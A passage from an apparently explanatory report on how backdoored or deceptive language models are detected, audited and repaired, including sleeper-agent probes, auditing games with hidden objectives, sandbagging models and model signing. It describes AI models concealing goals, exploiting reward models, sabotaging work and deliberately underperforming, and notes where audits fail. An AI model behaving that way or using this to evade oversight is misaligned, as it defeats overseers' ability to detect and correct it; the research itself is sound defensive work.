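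Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. One of their methods, which searched for the trigger instead of the behaviour, ranked the trigger just as highly in these harmless controls as in the backdoored models. The method had found something the model learned to recognise during fine-tuning, which is not necessarily a backdoor, but it would have seemed successful if the only comparison had been with the base model.

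Weight differences can also help while a model is in use. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, recorded how strongly a model's activations normally align with directions like $u_i$, then flagged any prompt that pushed this alignment outside its normal range. In nine experiments on backdoored models, this method caught 93% to 100% of triggered uses, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary prompts. Such a monitor could protect a buyer who did not find the trigger beforehand, although a service with a million prompts a day might still get thousands of false alarms.

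### Linear probes

A linear probe makes its comparison within one model. It looks for a direction in the activations that distinguishes two kinds of text. A common way to build one is to subtract the average activations for one kind from those for the other:

$$v = \bar{h}_{yes} - \bar{h}_{no}.$$

The probe then scores a new prompt with activations $h$ by computing $v \cdot h$. A high score means the prompt resembles the "yes" examples.

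In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic tried this on the models from its Sleeper Agents experiment. It built a probe from the question "Are you a helpful AI?", answered once with "no" and once with "yes", without using the trigger or any insecure code. The probe still separated coding prompts that would produce insecure code from those that wouldn't, with a ROC-AUC of 0.993, before the model wrote anything. On a version of the model without a backdoor, the probe showed no difference between the two kinds of prompt.

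The choice of question mattered less than one might expect. Some probes built from factual questions unrelated to danger scored up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions scored 0.953. The backdoor had such a large effect on the activations that many directions could detect it. Anthropic cautioned that this might be an artefact of how it had planted the backdoors. Zhong and Raghunathan later built similar probes for a different backdoored model. Their probes distinguished harmful from harmless requests but did not cleanly separate prompts with the trigger from those without it.

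Reese and colleagues report a broader test from TrojAI, on 40 language models with fixed triggers and responses. The Software Engineering Institute trained a separate probe for each backdoor at every layer, using labelled examples with and without the trigger. The best layer for each backdoor gave an average ROC-AUC of 0.935. This figure is slightly optimistic because the best layers were chosen from the test results, but performance was usually steady from about the fourth layer on.

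The average combines two very different groups. The mean best score was 0.998 when the training examples always placed the hidden response directly after the trigger, and 0.865 when the response could appear anywhere later in the text. This placement, which a buyer would not normally know, mattered more than the batch size, the number of training rounds or the length of the trigger.

A buyer would not have the labelled triggered examples either. Anthropic's probes don't need them, but without triggered prompts a buyer can't check whether such a probe works on a particular model. Probes are therefore more useful for monitoring a model in operation than for clearing it before use.

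### A trigger planted in pretraining

Most backdoors that researchers study come from fine-tuning, so a clean base model is available for comparison. Gaperon, a family of English and French models described in *Gaperon* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025), is a rare public exception. Its developers planted harmless triggers during pretraining, the initial training from scratch. One trigger, a sequence of three Latin words, makes the model switch from English to French.

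Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced this trigger through the version with eight billion parameters, Gaperon-8B. The trigger worked 98.9% of the time, and at least 96% of the time with the words in any other order except fully reversed. With no clean twin to use, the researchers compared the model with itself. They ran it once with the trigger and once with the trigger corrupted, then copied the activations of one component from the first run into the second. If $D$ is the model's preference for French over English, the component's contribution is

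$$\frac{D_{copied} - D_{corrupted}}{D_{trigger} - D_{corrupted}}.$$

A value of 1 would mean that copying this one component fully restored the switch to French.

The model combines the trigger words in roughly layers 3 to 7 of its 32 layers and carries the result forward at the position of the last token. A component in the final layer then accounts for about 62% of turning that result into French. Probes trained to distinguish French from English identified ordinary French text at every layer, but they classified the triggered text as English from about layer 17 to layer 26. Corrupting the last token's activations at any of these layers still stopped the switch to French, so the signal was present even where the probes missed it.

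A defender who monitored those layers for the hidden behaviour would therefore have missed it, even if they knew it was speaking French. Kulumba and colleagues did not try probes trained on examples of the trigger itself, as in the TrojAI experiment, so their result does not rule out that method.

In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) identified the attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) that respond to the triggers in Gaperon models of three sizes. For each trigger, they compared the ten most important heads with the ten that matter most for ordinary changes of language. The two groups shared three to six heads, when chance would give almost none. Dividing the number of shared heads by the number of distinct heads across both groups gives an overlap of 0.18 to 0.43.

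The backdoor thus relies partly on components that the model already needs for producing French or German. This fits the failure of the language probes, because in Gaperon-8B the heads that overlapped most clearly for French were in layers 27 and 30, after the layers where the probes failed. The overlap also makes the backdoor harder to find by searching for components with no normal purpose, and harder to remove without damaging the model's language abilities. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether a harmful backdoor would reuse existing components in the same way.

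## Blind audits of models with planted objectives

Researchers who test a detection method usually know what they planted, as Petrowitsch and colleagues did when they checked their word lists. In an auditing game, one team trains a model to hide something, and another team investigates the model without knowing what that is, much as the blue team in Bochum searched its four chips.

### A model that exploited its graders

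In March 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave such a model to four teams. Its hidden objective concerned reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training in place of human judges. The model gave whatever answers it expected reward models to score highly, even when this made the answers odd or worse, and it concealed that it was doing so. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, describe three stages of training:

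1. The researchers trained the model on invented documents about 52 flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to answers with needless decimal places or film recommendations.
2. They rewarded it for exploiting most of these flaws but held a few back. The model exploited flaws it had never been rewarded for exploiting, so it had learned a general aim and not just a list of habits.
3. They trained it to keep the objective secret under questioning.

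*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams in a blind audit found the planted objective. The teams had different levels of access. *Diff Mining* (2026) notes that even tens of researcher-hours did not guarantee success.

Simply asking the model was useless. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, give the success rate of direct questions as 0%. Two tricks worked better because they avoided the role in which the model had learned to keep quiet. When auditors had the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, 1.2% of samples revealed something about the reward-model flaws. When they had it continue a text about "the assistant", 11.4% did. Even the lower rate is useful, because the chance of at least one revealing sample in 100 is

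$$1 - (1 - 0.012)^{100} \approx 70\%.$$

The auditor still has to recognise that sample among 99 others.

Access to the training data made the audit far easier. Marks (2025), in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, admits that the invented documents more or less describe what is wrong with the model, so an auditor who finds one understands most of the problem. The data also helped indirectly, because the researchers had used those same documents to train the teams' interpretability tool, a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into labelled components.

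Sheshadri and Gupta's team rebuilt the model from a public Llama model with 70 billion parameters, and this version was harder to audit. After the third stage of training, both sampling tricks almost never worked. An ordinary sparse autoencoder did contain a component that became active whenever the model exploited a flaw. But the researchers already knew the planted objective and found the component using prompts from the training data. In the original Llama model, the same component responded mainly to chemistry and other technical subjects. The researchers did not test whether a blind team would have understood it.

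### Automated auditors

People can play a given auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (July 2025) describes AI agents that can replay a game from scratch as often as researchers like. An agent with chat, interpretability and data-analysis tools solved the March game in 13% of attempts. It tended to stick with its first idea, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data mattered most. These rates may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers had developed the agent on the same game.

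Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested the kind of audit Anthropic runs before releasing a model in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (January 2026). They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data, and added two benign ones. An agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a human auditor had two hours to review the results. The auditor classified all five models correctly from their behaviour alone.

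The agent's own reports and scores would have exposed only one of the three sabotaging models. The agent had recorded clear sabotage by the other two, but this evidence was lost when it averaged and summarised thousands of conversations. However, nobody had trained these models to hide, and one wrote about its "hidden goal" in its reasoning.

### The UK AI Security Institute's game

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a much harder auditing game at the UK government's AI Security Institute. Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test of ability. The red team prepared two sandbagging models and three benign ones. One sandbagger, Cedar, imitated a much smaller model on many tasks unless the prompt contained a password. The other, Oak, underperformed only on hacking challenges. The red team also gave some models harmless quirks, such as frequent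 double negatives, to provoke false positives.

The blue team was in a similar position to a cautious buyer. It had the models' weights and a small model it could trust, but no training data and no information about how the red team had trained the models. The rules also barred it from working out which public model each one came from, though a buyer would often know this.

The blue team spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and running linear probes, and correctly classified one of the five models. It was at least 90% confident that each of the three benign models was sandbagging, and it recommended Cedar as the only model safe to deploy. The probes correctly pointed to deception in one sandbagger, but they also reacted to the planted oddities, and the team did not trust them.

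In a second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Fine-tuning Cedar on a single correct answer to a test question sharply raised its scores, and the team's confidence that Cedar was sandbagging rose from 25% to 96%. The team also cleared one benign model. But the team lost confidence in its correct verdict on Oak, so it finished with two right out of five, still worse than guessing.

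In later analysis, one correct example from the relevant test was enough to restore both sandbaggers' full performance, and the blue team would probably have caught Oak if it had found time to try this on the hacking challenges. But some benign models also improved, so the method removes sandbagging more reliably than it detects it. Taylor and colleagues also warn that they cannot estimate general detection rates from so few models and one blue team.

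### AuditBench: success by tool and behaviour

With AuditBench, researchers can compare tools on many more models, 56 in total. Its developers planted 14 behaviours in Llama, from flattery to a quiet preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They made four versions of the model for each behaviour, combining two ways of planting it (example conversations or invented documents describing it) with two methods of training the model not to confess.

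An AI agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It submitted ten guesses per attempt and succeeded if any was right.

| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus summaries of conversations run by Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a second AI model that writes openings for the suspect's replies | 51.6% |
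| Chat, plus a second AI model that gets the suspect to write user messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a second AI model that gives the suspect raw text to continue | 58.0% |

The three best tools don't examine the weights, but they need control over the exact text that enters the model, which anyone running an open-weight model has and a customer of a chat service may not. When the agent had the same tricks available but no help from the second model, it did no better than with chat alone, partly because it often didn't use them. In two-thirds of the attempts where it could have given the model raw text to continue, it never did so.

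Tools that read or change activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on models with the stronger secrecy training. Their value therefore seems to depend heavily on how the model learned its behaviour. Models altered to be more honest often reported faults they did not have, which led the agent to follow false leads.

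Success also varied widely with the behaviour:

| Hidden behaviour | Chat only | With another tool |
|---|---|---|
| Withholds information from users who might harm animals | 60 of 64 | 37 of 64 (Petri) |
| Agrees with users who are wrong | 17 of 64 | 41 of 64 (Petri) |
| Argues against AI regulation (one model) | 1 of 16 | 8 of 16 (sparse autoencoder), 15 of 16 (raw text) |
| Gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers (two models) | Rarely | 15 of 16 and 14 of 16 (user messages) |

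Flattery and self-promotion were easy to find because they appear in ordinary replies. The bias towards Anthropic researchers shows up only when a user claims to work at Anthropic, so the agent had no reason to test for it until the model wrote messages from such users. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports a similar pattern for 163 models with planted biases in clinical decisions. An agent identified racial bias most often, then gender bias, then age bias. When the agent could only chat with the models, it did best on those that mentioned the bias in their written reasoning.

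How the researchers trained a model affected the agent's success as much as the choice of tool did. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest type of model, which had learned from documents and had the weaker secrecy training. It succeeded 22.2% of the time on the hardest type, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger secrecy training. On the hardest type, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

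Even these rates overstate how well a buyer could expect to do. The agent knew that every model had a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark doesn't measure false positives. An attempt could also count as successful despite nine wrong guesses.

### Weights and training data

Examining behaviour alone was enough to catch Anthropic's overt saboteurs, but it can completely miss a narrow hidden aim. Lamerton and Roger trained models to favour one politician in harmful ways under particular conditions and to act normally otherwise. Auditors who could see only prompts and replies detected nothing in any model until the researchers told them which politician to ask about. Even then, no technique exposed the loyalty in more than 17% of samples.

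Screening the training data worked much better. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model rate how suspicious 100 random training conversations looked. When one conversation in eight was poisoned, seven received the highest rating, and five of those were poisoned. When one in 32 was poisoned, three received the highest rating, and one of those was poisoned. At that rate, a sample of 100 would contain only about three poisoned conversations, but finding one is enough reason to investigate.

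Someone who buys an open-weight model can rarely do this, because developers usually publish the weights without the training data. The buyer can instead retrain the model, which was the blue team's best method in the UK game, or try newer methods that use the weights. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights that makes a model describe its own unusual behaviour. They trained it on nearly 600 models with known behaviours, all fine-tuned from the same original model, and the adapter then worked on other models derived from that original.

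With this adapter, the AuditBench agent succeeded 59% of the time, which Shenoy and colleagues compare with 53% for the next best tool and 44% for the best earlier tool that needs weights. But raw-text prompting scored 58.0% in the revised AuditBench results, so the adapter's lead over the best behavioural tool may be negligible. On the UK institute's two sandbaggers, 33.0% of the adapter's descriptions mentioned deliberate underperformance, compared with 15.8% on similar models that did not sandbag. This difference is useful evidence but far from conclusive. The adapter also describes behaviours that a model doesn't have when there are none to find, which is a serious drawback for a buyer whose model is probably clean.

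Weights could be more useful than data in at least one case. Shenoy and colleagues tested nine models that complied with harmful requests written in a cipher. The training data was either harmless or encrypted, so someone reading it might not have noticed anything wrong. The adapter's descriptions revealed the missing safeguards at least once in seven of the nine models, although they never mentioned the cipher. Lamerton and Roger likewise warn that an attacker may be able to craft data that passes screening. Ideally, an auditor would have both the weights and the data. A buyer with only the weights should not expect the success rates of auditors who could also search the training data.

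### Planted behaviours and real ones

All these rates come from models that researchers altered on purpose, and real hidden behaviour may be harder to find. Minder and colleagues showed that narrow fine-tuning leaves obvious traces. AuditBench's developers accept that their models may therefore be easier to audit than models whose problems emerged more diffusely. Ryan Greenblatt, commenting on Marks's essay, says today's models are bad at keeping secrets, which makes questioning them look more effective than it would be against the systems Greenblatt worries about most.

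Marks largely agrees, and sees a "huge risk" of developing techniques that work only on such test models. The argument for planting behaviours is that researchers know what is there and can count what an audit misses. With an ordinary model, they can check whether a finding is real but not whether the list of findings is complete. AuditBench partly addresses the risk by varying the training, which makes it easy to spot a tool that works on only one type of model. Marks also suggests auditing models whose faults became known after release, such as the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew for excessive flattery. In real audits, Anthropic's agents found unplanned behaviours in Claude 4, but nobody knows how many they missed. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) still describes it as unclear whether a tool's benefits on planted behaviours carry over to natural ones.

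The bias may also be in the opposite direction. Taylor and colleagues point out that their red team trained the sandbagging in directly, which may have made it harder to detect than sandbagging that arises by accident. If a model had to reason about how to underperform, auditors might see this in its written reasoning.

How much the objection matters depends on what the buyer fears. Deliberate tampering is itself a planted behaviour, so a buyer worried about an attacker should mainly doubt whether the test models' behaviours are hidden as well as a real attacker's would be, and they probably are not. The UK red team won even though it was not allowed to train its models against detectors that read activations, and a real attacker would not face that restriction.

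## What can be proved about a model or its training

An audit that finds no trojan does not prove that the model has none, so some researchers have looked for guarantees that hold against every attacker, including one who knows exactly how the defence works.

The best-known result favours the attacker. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that there are backdoors no efficient test can detect, where an efficient test is one whose running time stays manageable as models grow. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions that certain mathematical problems have no efficient solution.

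The theorem leaves open whether backdoors in ordinary trained models can be detected. The version that applies to any model assumes a tester who can only send inputs and read outputs. Against a tester who can read the weights, the proof covers only particular training methods for very simple models, which are far from a modern language model. The theorem also has little bearing on poisoned training data, which Goldwasser and colleagues thought would probably leave detectable traces.

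*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a more encouraging result about poisoned data. Suppose the labels on the training examples are the attacker's only means of teaching a model which inputs count as triggers. A defender can then reconstruct that rule by the same training, using the same number of labelled examples. The attacker therefore cannot use this method to plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

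Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters. When the rule depended on one secret position in a list of numbers, the backdoored models applied it to new lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's reconstructions were 85% to 93% accurate. When the rule mixed all the positions using secret multipliers, neither the models nor the reconstructions did better than guessing. But the defender needs representative examples of triggers, which a buyer with an unfamiliar model doesn't have. The theorem is also about reconstructing a trigger rule, and doesn't guarantee that anyone can tell whether a model has a backdoor.

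### The defendability game

If a defender can't always find a backdoor by inspecting a model, it may still be possible to recognise the trigger when somebody uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game between an attacker and a defender. The game concerns a class of functions that answer 0 or 1, such as all decision trees up to a certain size:

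1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and a clean function $f$ from the class.
2. Chance picks the trigger $x^*$ from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must answer differently from $f$ on the trigger, but the two may disagree on at most a small share $\varepsilon$ of inputs:

$$P\left(f^*(x) \neq f(x)\right) \leq \varepsilon, \qquad f^*(x^*) \neq f(x^*).$$

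4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives the clean function with a random input, or the backdoored function with its trigger. The defender can read the whole function and run it on other inputs, then has to say which case it is.

The defender wins if it answers correctly or if the attacker broke the rules in step 3. A defender who guesses wins half the time. A class is defendable if a single method lets the defender win almost every time against every attacker.

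Real attackers choose their own triggers, so step 2 gives the defender an unrealistic advantage. Christiano and colleagues include it because defence would otherwise be impossible. A proof that the defender can win is therefore less reassuring than a buyer would like. Proving that the defender can't win is more worrying, because it means the defender loses even with this advantage.

With unlimited computing power, the defender can win by training replacements. The defender collects a sample of the suspect function's answers, learns a new function from them, and uses it to predict the answer on the input in question. If $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, a sample of 200,000 inputs has at most a 20% chance of including any input where the backdoored function differs from the clean one. The defender repeats this with many samples, and if most of the new functions give a different answer from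 the suspect function, the input is probably the trigger. The student models in TrojAI relied on much the same idea.

How well this works depends on the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs for which the class contains every possible pattern of answers. A class with a high VC dimension is flexible and takes more examples to learn. Christiano and colleagues proved that the best defender's chance of losing is roughly proportional to the VC dimension times $\varepsilon$, until it reaches 50%, the same as guessing. For a neural network with billions of weights, the VC dimension can also be in the billions, so the guarantee would cover only backdoors that change extremely few answers.

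That defence can take exponential time. With a realistic limit on computing, the results depend on the class:

- If an algorithm can efficiently learn every function in the class from examples, a defender can efficiently defend the class by the same voting method.
- Learning is not always necessary. Decision trees have a much faster defence, provided that all inputs are equally likely.
- Circuits of logic gates, with a size that grows moderately with the input, have no efficient defence under cryptographic assumptions. The defender can do barely better than guessing.

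The defence for decision trees only has to look at how the tree reached its answer. A tree asks yes-or-no questions about individual bits of the input, so a branch with $k$ questions receives one random input in $2^k$. Take trees with at most 1,000 branches, and a backdoor that may change at most one answer in $2^{40}$, or about a trillion. The clean and backdoored trees disagree on every input that follows the same two branches as the trigger, so those branches must have at least 40 questions between them, and one of them at least 20. A random trigger would reach such a long branch of the clean tree with a probability of at most

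$$\frac{1000}{2^{20}} \approx 0.1\%.$$

The long branch is therefore almost certainly in the backdoored tree. The defender can count the questions and raise the alarm at 20. Christiano and colleagues want more defences of this kind, which examine how a model computes an answer, but they have few examples.

The result on circuits counts against finding one method that protects all neural networks, because large networks can compute anything that such circuits can. The proof uses obfuscation, rewriting a program so that nobody can work out how it operates. Christiano and colleagues reasonably think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the construction in their proof, but a malicious supplier need not use ordinary training.

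### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Some methods neutralise a backdoor whether or not anyone can detect it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares them to washing your hands without first checking for germs.

Their simplest method is for tasks where the correct answer is close to a linear function of the inputs. To get an answer for an input $x^*$, the user never relies on what the model says about $x^*$. Instead, the user picks two random inputs on a straight line through $x^*$, at distances $t_1$ and $t_2$ from it, and asks the model about those. If the answers are $y_1$ and $y_2$, extending the line back gives

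$$y^* = y_1 - t_1\,\frac{y_2 - y_1}{t_2 - t_1}.$$

With answers of 16 at distance 6 and 19 at distance 9, the estimate is 10. It would still be 10 if the model had been trained to answer 50 at $x^*$. The two points are sampled so that each, taken alone, is a uniformly random input, and an accurate model answers most such inputs correctly. Some of the sampled points may also have corrupted answers, so the user repeats the procedure and takes the median estimate.

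The method assumes that the model is accurate on average, which the user can check with a modest number of test examples. It also assumes that the true answers are close to a function of a known, simple type and that the inputs follow a known distribution. Goldwasser and colleagues have proofs for linear functions, polynomials, and a family that includes shallow decision trees. The proofs assume nothing about how the supplier built the model, and the user doesn't need its weights.

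In return, the user gets nearly the same answer as a clean model would give, meaning one chosen without reference to the suspect model. In the linear case, this holds for every input, even one the attacker selected, with a negligible chance of failure. For the family that includes shallow decision trees, the procedure produces a whole clean model rather than one answer at a time.

The number of queries needed to clean one answer in the linear case does not grow with the number of input features $n$, whereas learning the function from scratch takes at least on the order of $n$ examples. But the basic method magnifies errors, so to guarantee a final answer within $\delta$ of the clean one, it needs a model that is within $\delta/(20n)$ of the linear function on most inputs. With 100 features, the model's error on those inputs can be at most 1/2,000 of the error allowed in the final answer.

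These guarantees don't extend to chatbots, because nobody has a simple formula for the right reply to a question in English. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could one day work on real models.

### Removal in practice

Practical repair methods work on real language models, but without a guarantee. The obvious method is to try to remove the backdoor by fine-tuning the model on clean data. *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (2022) reported that this worked easily. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) found that models cleaned by existing methods regained their backdoors after a few rounds of training on backdoored examples. A model that had never had the backdoor resisted the same training, which suggests that the repairs had left some trace of the backdoor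 in the cleaned models.

Recent tests on language models are no more reassuring, and Reese and colleagues still call backdoor removal unsolved. In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) planted six backdoors in each of two four-billion-parameter models. Fine-tuning on clean data lowered the average attack success rate from about 99% to 69% in one model and 65% in the other, but it nearly eliminated some backdoors and left others almost untouched. A buyer who doesn't know the trigger can't tell which of these happened.

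More elaborate methods did better but had drawbacks. One that doesn't require knowing the trigger reduced the success rate to 5% in the first model, but the model lost 15% of its performance on standard tests and gave harmful responses more often. The same method left the rate at 63% in the second model. Kim and colleagues' own method edits the weights to remove the direction in the activations that the trigger produces. It reduced the rates to 2% and 5% with little damage, but somebody has to identify the trigger first.

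In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested an indirect way to remove backdoors whose triggers are unknown. They planted a second, known backdoor in an eight-billion-parameter model and then trained the model to ignore it, hoping that the unknown one would disappear too. Across 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor was enough to erase about 56% of the original ones. In some of the other cases, the old trigger set off the new payload. After the model was trained to ignore the second backdoor, the original worked less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs. The result is promising, but it comes from a single small model, and the researchers still found traces of the trigger in a repaired model's activations.

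Clean training can also make a problem harder to notice. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) trained models on insecure code, which made them misbehave in general conversation, then trained them on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless answers. The models could then pass the standard tests, but still misbehaved when a prompt asked for the answer as Python code. In *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), adding 100,000 clean examples to 5,000 poisoned ones in the same fine-tuning run raised a model's rate of answering a trigger name in German from 0% to 72%.

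### Proving which data a model learned from

A buyer could instead ask the supplier to prove how it trained the model. Repeating the whole training run would be the simplest check, but it costs as much as the original, and small differences between machines mean that even an honest repeat ends with slightly different weights. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose something cheaper. The supplier gives a trusted auditor the training data, the code and the checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. The auditor then makes three checks:

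1. **Starting point and order.** The supplier must derive the random starting weights and the order of the data from a digital fingerprint of the dataset. Changing a single bit of the data would change both completely, so a supplier can't easily invent a false dataset that leads to the finished model.
2. **Memory.** A model predicts examples it has just seen better than similar ones it hasn't. For an example $d$ and weights $W$, the auditor calculates

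$$M(d, W) = \text{average loss on unseen examples} - \text{loss on } d,$$

where loss measures prediction error. $M$ should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trained on $d$. Testing 1% of the data is enough to expose checkpoints that did not come from the declared training.
3. **Partial retraining.** The auditor repeats the training between a few pairs of checkpoints, especially where the weights moved unusually far, and compares the results.

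The first two checks take about 1.3% as much computing as the original training. For a training run that cost \$100 million, they would cost about \$1.3 million, plus the cost of the retraining. The auditor also needs suitable hardware and access to the supplier's most closely guarded data. Choi and colleagues tested the checks on models with at most a billion parameters. The protocol doesn't cover reinforcement learning, now a common stage in training language models, and it is unclear whether later work has extended it to do so.

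Choi and colleagues say their method can't yet detect inserted backdoors, because it misses small additions of undeclared data and small edits to the weights. Clarke and colleagues cite work in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor, regardless of the amount of clean data. At 1,000 tokens each, those documents would make up about 0.05% of the data between two checkpoints in Choi and colleagues' main experiment. The smallest undeclared addition they tested was 5%, 100 times as much.

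Even a perfect proof would establish only which data the supplier used. Someone would still have to recognise the poisoned examples in that data, and the models trained on encrypted requests in the audits above show that harmful data can look innocent.

Cryptography offers stronger proofs that a supplier carried out a training procedure correctly, but Choi and colleagues consider them impractically slow for this purpose. Goldwasser and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that such a proof takes the supplier considerably more work than the training, and that it must also cover the random numbers used in training. This kind of proof suits a buyer who specifies the whole procedure and only rents the computers. Most buyers also rely on the supplier to choose the procedure, and a proof that the supplier followed it does not show whether the procedure was honest.

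### Proving which model gave an answer

Customers who use a model over the internet also have to worry that the supplier might show auditors one model and run another. A proof of output addresses this. The supplier first publishes a cryptographic commitment, a short code that fixes the weights without revealing them. With each output, it then sends a proof that these weights produce that output from the customer's input. The customer can check the proof without seeing the weights.

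As with proofs of training, the supplier has to do much more computing than the task itself requires, and here the extra computing is repeated for every answer the customer wants proved. An auditor who already has a copy of the weights can instead rerun the model on a sample of inputs and compare the answers. This takes less computing than a proof, about as much as producing those answers the first time. The auditor also needs the supplier's settings and random choices, and has to allow for small numerical differences between machines. People who run an open-weight model on their own computers need none of this, since a file signature can confirm that they have the version the developer released.

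A proof of output can stop a supplier from swapping models after an audit, but it can't reveal a backdoor in the model that the auditors saw. If the weights contain a backdoor and the input contains its trigger, the harmful answer is the correct output of that model, and the proof will be valid.

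## Trusting the supplier: accredited foundries, signed files and government rules

Buyers who can't show by testing or proof that a chip or model is clean often judge the supplier instead. The US military has bought chips on this basis for more than twenty years, and this has limited its access to advanced technology.

### The Trusted Foundry programme

According to the Potomac Institute's *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (2025), the US National Security Agency (NSA) opened its own secure laboratory in 1990 to make chips for the defence community, run by the company National Semiconductor. But each new generation of chips needed a more expensive factory, and most manufacturing moved to Asia. *Trusted Defense Microelectronics* (Mak, 2015), testimony to Congress from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes the resulting fear that foreign suppliers would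 give adversaries more chances to corrupt chips or steal designs.

In 2004 the Defense Department and the NSA started the Trusted Foundry programme. They signed a contract with IBM, the only US-based company that could securely make the advanced chips they needed. They had little power to make other companies compete for the work, because military orders are small, often unusual, and may continue for decades, while commercial foundries depend on huge orders for products that soon go out of date.

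Two years later the department opened the programme to companies with older technology. The Defense Microelectronics Activity, a Pentagon office, accredits suppliers by assessing the people and processes involved in designing, making and distributing a chip. Accreditation includes security clearances for the site and the staff. This makes an employee less likely to tamper with a layout, but it would not reveal tampering by a cleared employee.

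By August 2014 there were 64 accredited suppliers. Apart from IBM, 15 of them could manufacture chips, but none offered the leading-edge technology that the department needed. Industry officials told the GAO that this was the main reason contractors made little use of suppliers other than IBM. The GAO counted 90 nm or smaller as "leading-edge"; 90 nm is the generation of the oldest chip in the Bochum study.

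The dependence on IBM became a problem in October 2014, when IBM announced that it would transfer its chip factories to GlobalFoundries, a US-based company with foreign owners. The transfer was completed in July 2015. Mak testified that there was no near-term alternative. A Pentagon advisory board had called for urgent action on chip supply ten years earlier, but the department's strategy covered only preventing malicious content and protecting secrets, not the possibility that its one trusted supplier would change owners.

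The government kept using the same factories but changed the legal arrangements around them. According to an earlier study by the Potomac Institute, a national security review of the sale led to a separate US subsidiary with its own security agreement. GlobalFoundries has since won another ten-year contract, the third in the series. I-Connect007's *U.S. Government Awards GlobalFoundries New $3.1 Billion, 10-Year Contract* quotes the company as saying it offers several levels of security, so that each military project can choose what it needs.

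### From trusted factories to evidence about parts

The Defense Department has developed a second approach, called Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance. It relies on evidence gathered about each part, from design onwards, instead of the factory's accreditation. Aviation Today's *Mitigating Risks in the Commercial Microelectronics Supply Chain* (2023) reports on a panel that compared the two. The panel considered access to commercial chips essential for getting parts that perform well at an affordable price. The military can't use most of those chips if a rule limits it to a few accredited factories.

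The two approaches also protect against different things. Victoria Coleman, who explained the panel's review, said that Trusted Foundry covers only fabrication and mainly protects classified information while a commercial company makes the part. She said the newer approach covers the part's whole life and protects better against tampering. The Potomac Institute disputes that Trusted Foundry covers only fabrication. It calls the name a misnomer because the programme also accredits companies that design, package and test chips. But even accrediting every supplier in the chain does not involve measuring the finished chip.

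Every method of inspecting chips has gaps. A power measurement can miss a small trojan, and inspecting a chip under a microscope destroys it. Even a perfect inspection of the finished chip would not undo a leak of a classified design. These limits help explain why the department kept paying for a trusted foundry.

### How model signing works

Most people who download an AI model can't get it from an accredited supplier, but they can check that the files are the ones a particular developer released. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, worked with engineers from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer to produce a standard way to do this.

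The method starts with a hash, a short code that a program calculates from a file. A widely used hash function, SHA-256, always gives 256 bits, whether the file is a page of text or hundreds of gigabytes of weights. Changing one weight gives a completely different hash. An attacker who wanted to replace a file with a malicious one that had the same hash would have to try about

$$2^{256} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{77}$$

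files. At a billion billion attempts a second, this would take more than $10^{51}$ years.

A hash on the download page is not enough, though, because an attacker who can replace the model can probably replace the hash as well. The developer therefore adds a digital signature:

1. The developer calculates the hash of every file in the model. Besides the weights, these include the configuration and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens.
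2. The developer lists the files and their hashes in a manifest.
3. The developer signs the manifest with a private key, a secret number. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but only the holder of the private key can produce it.
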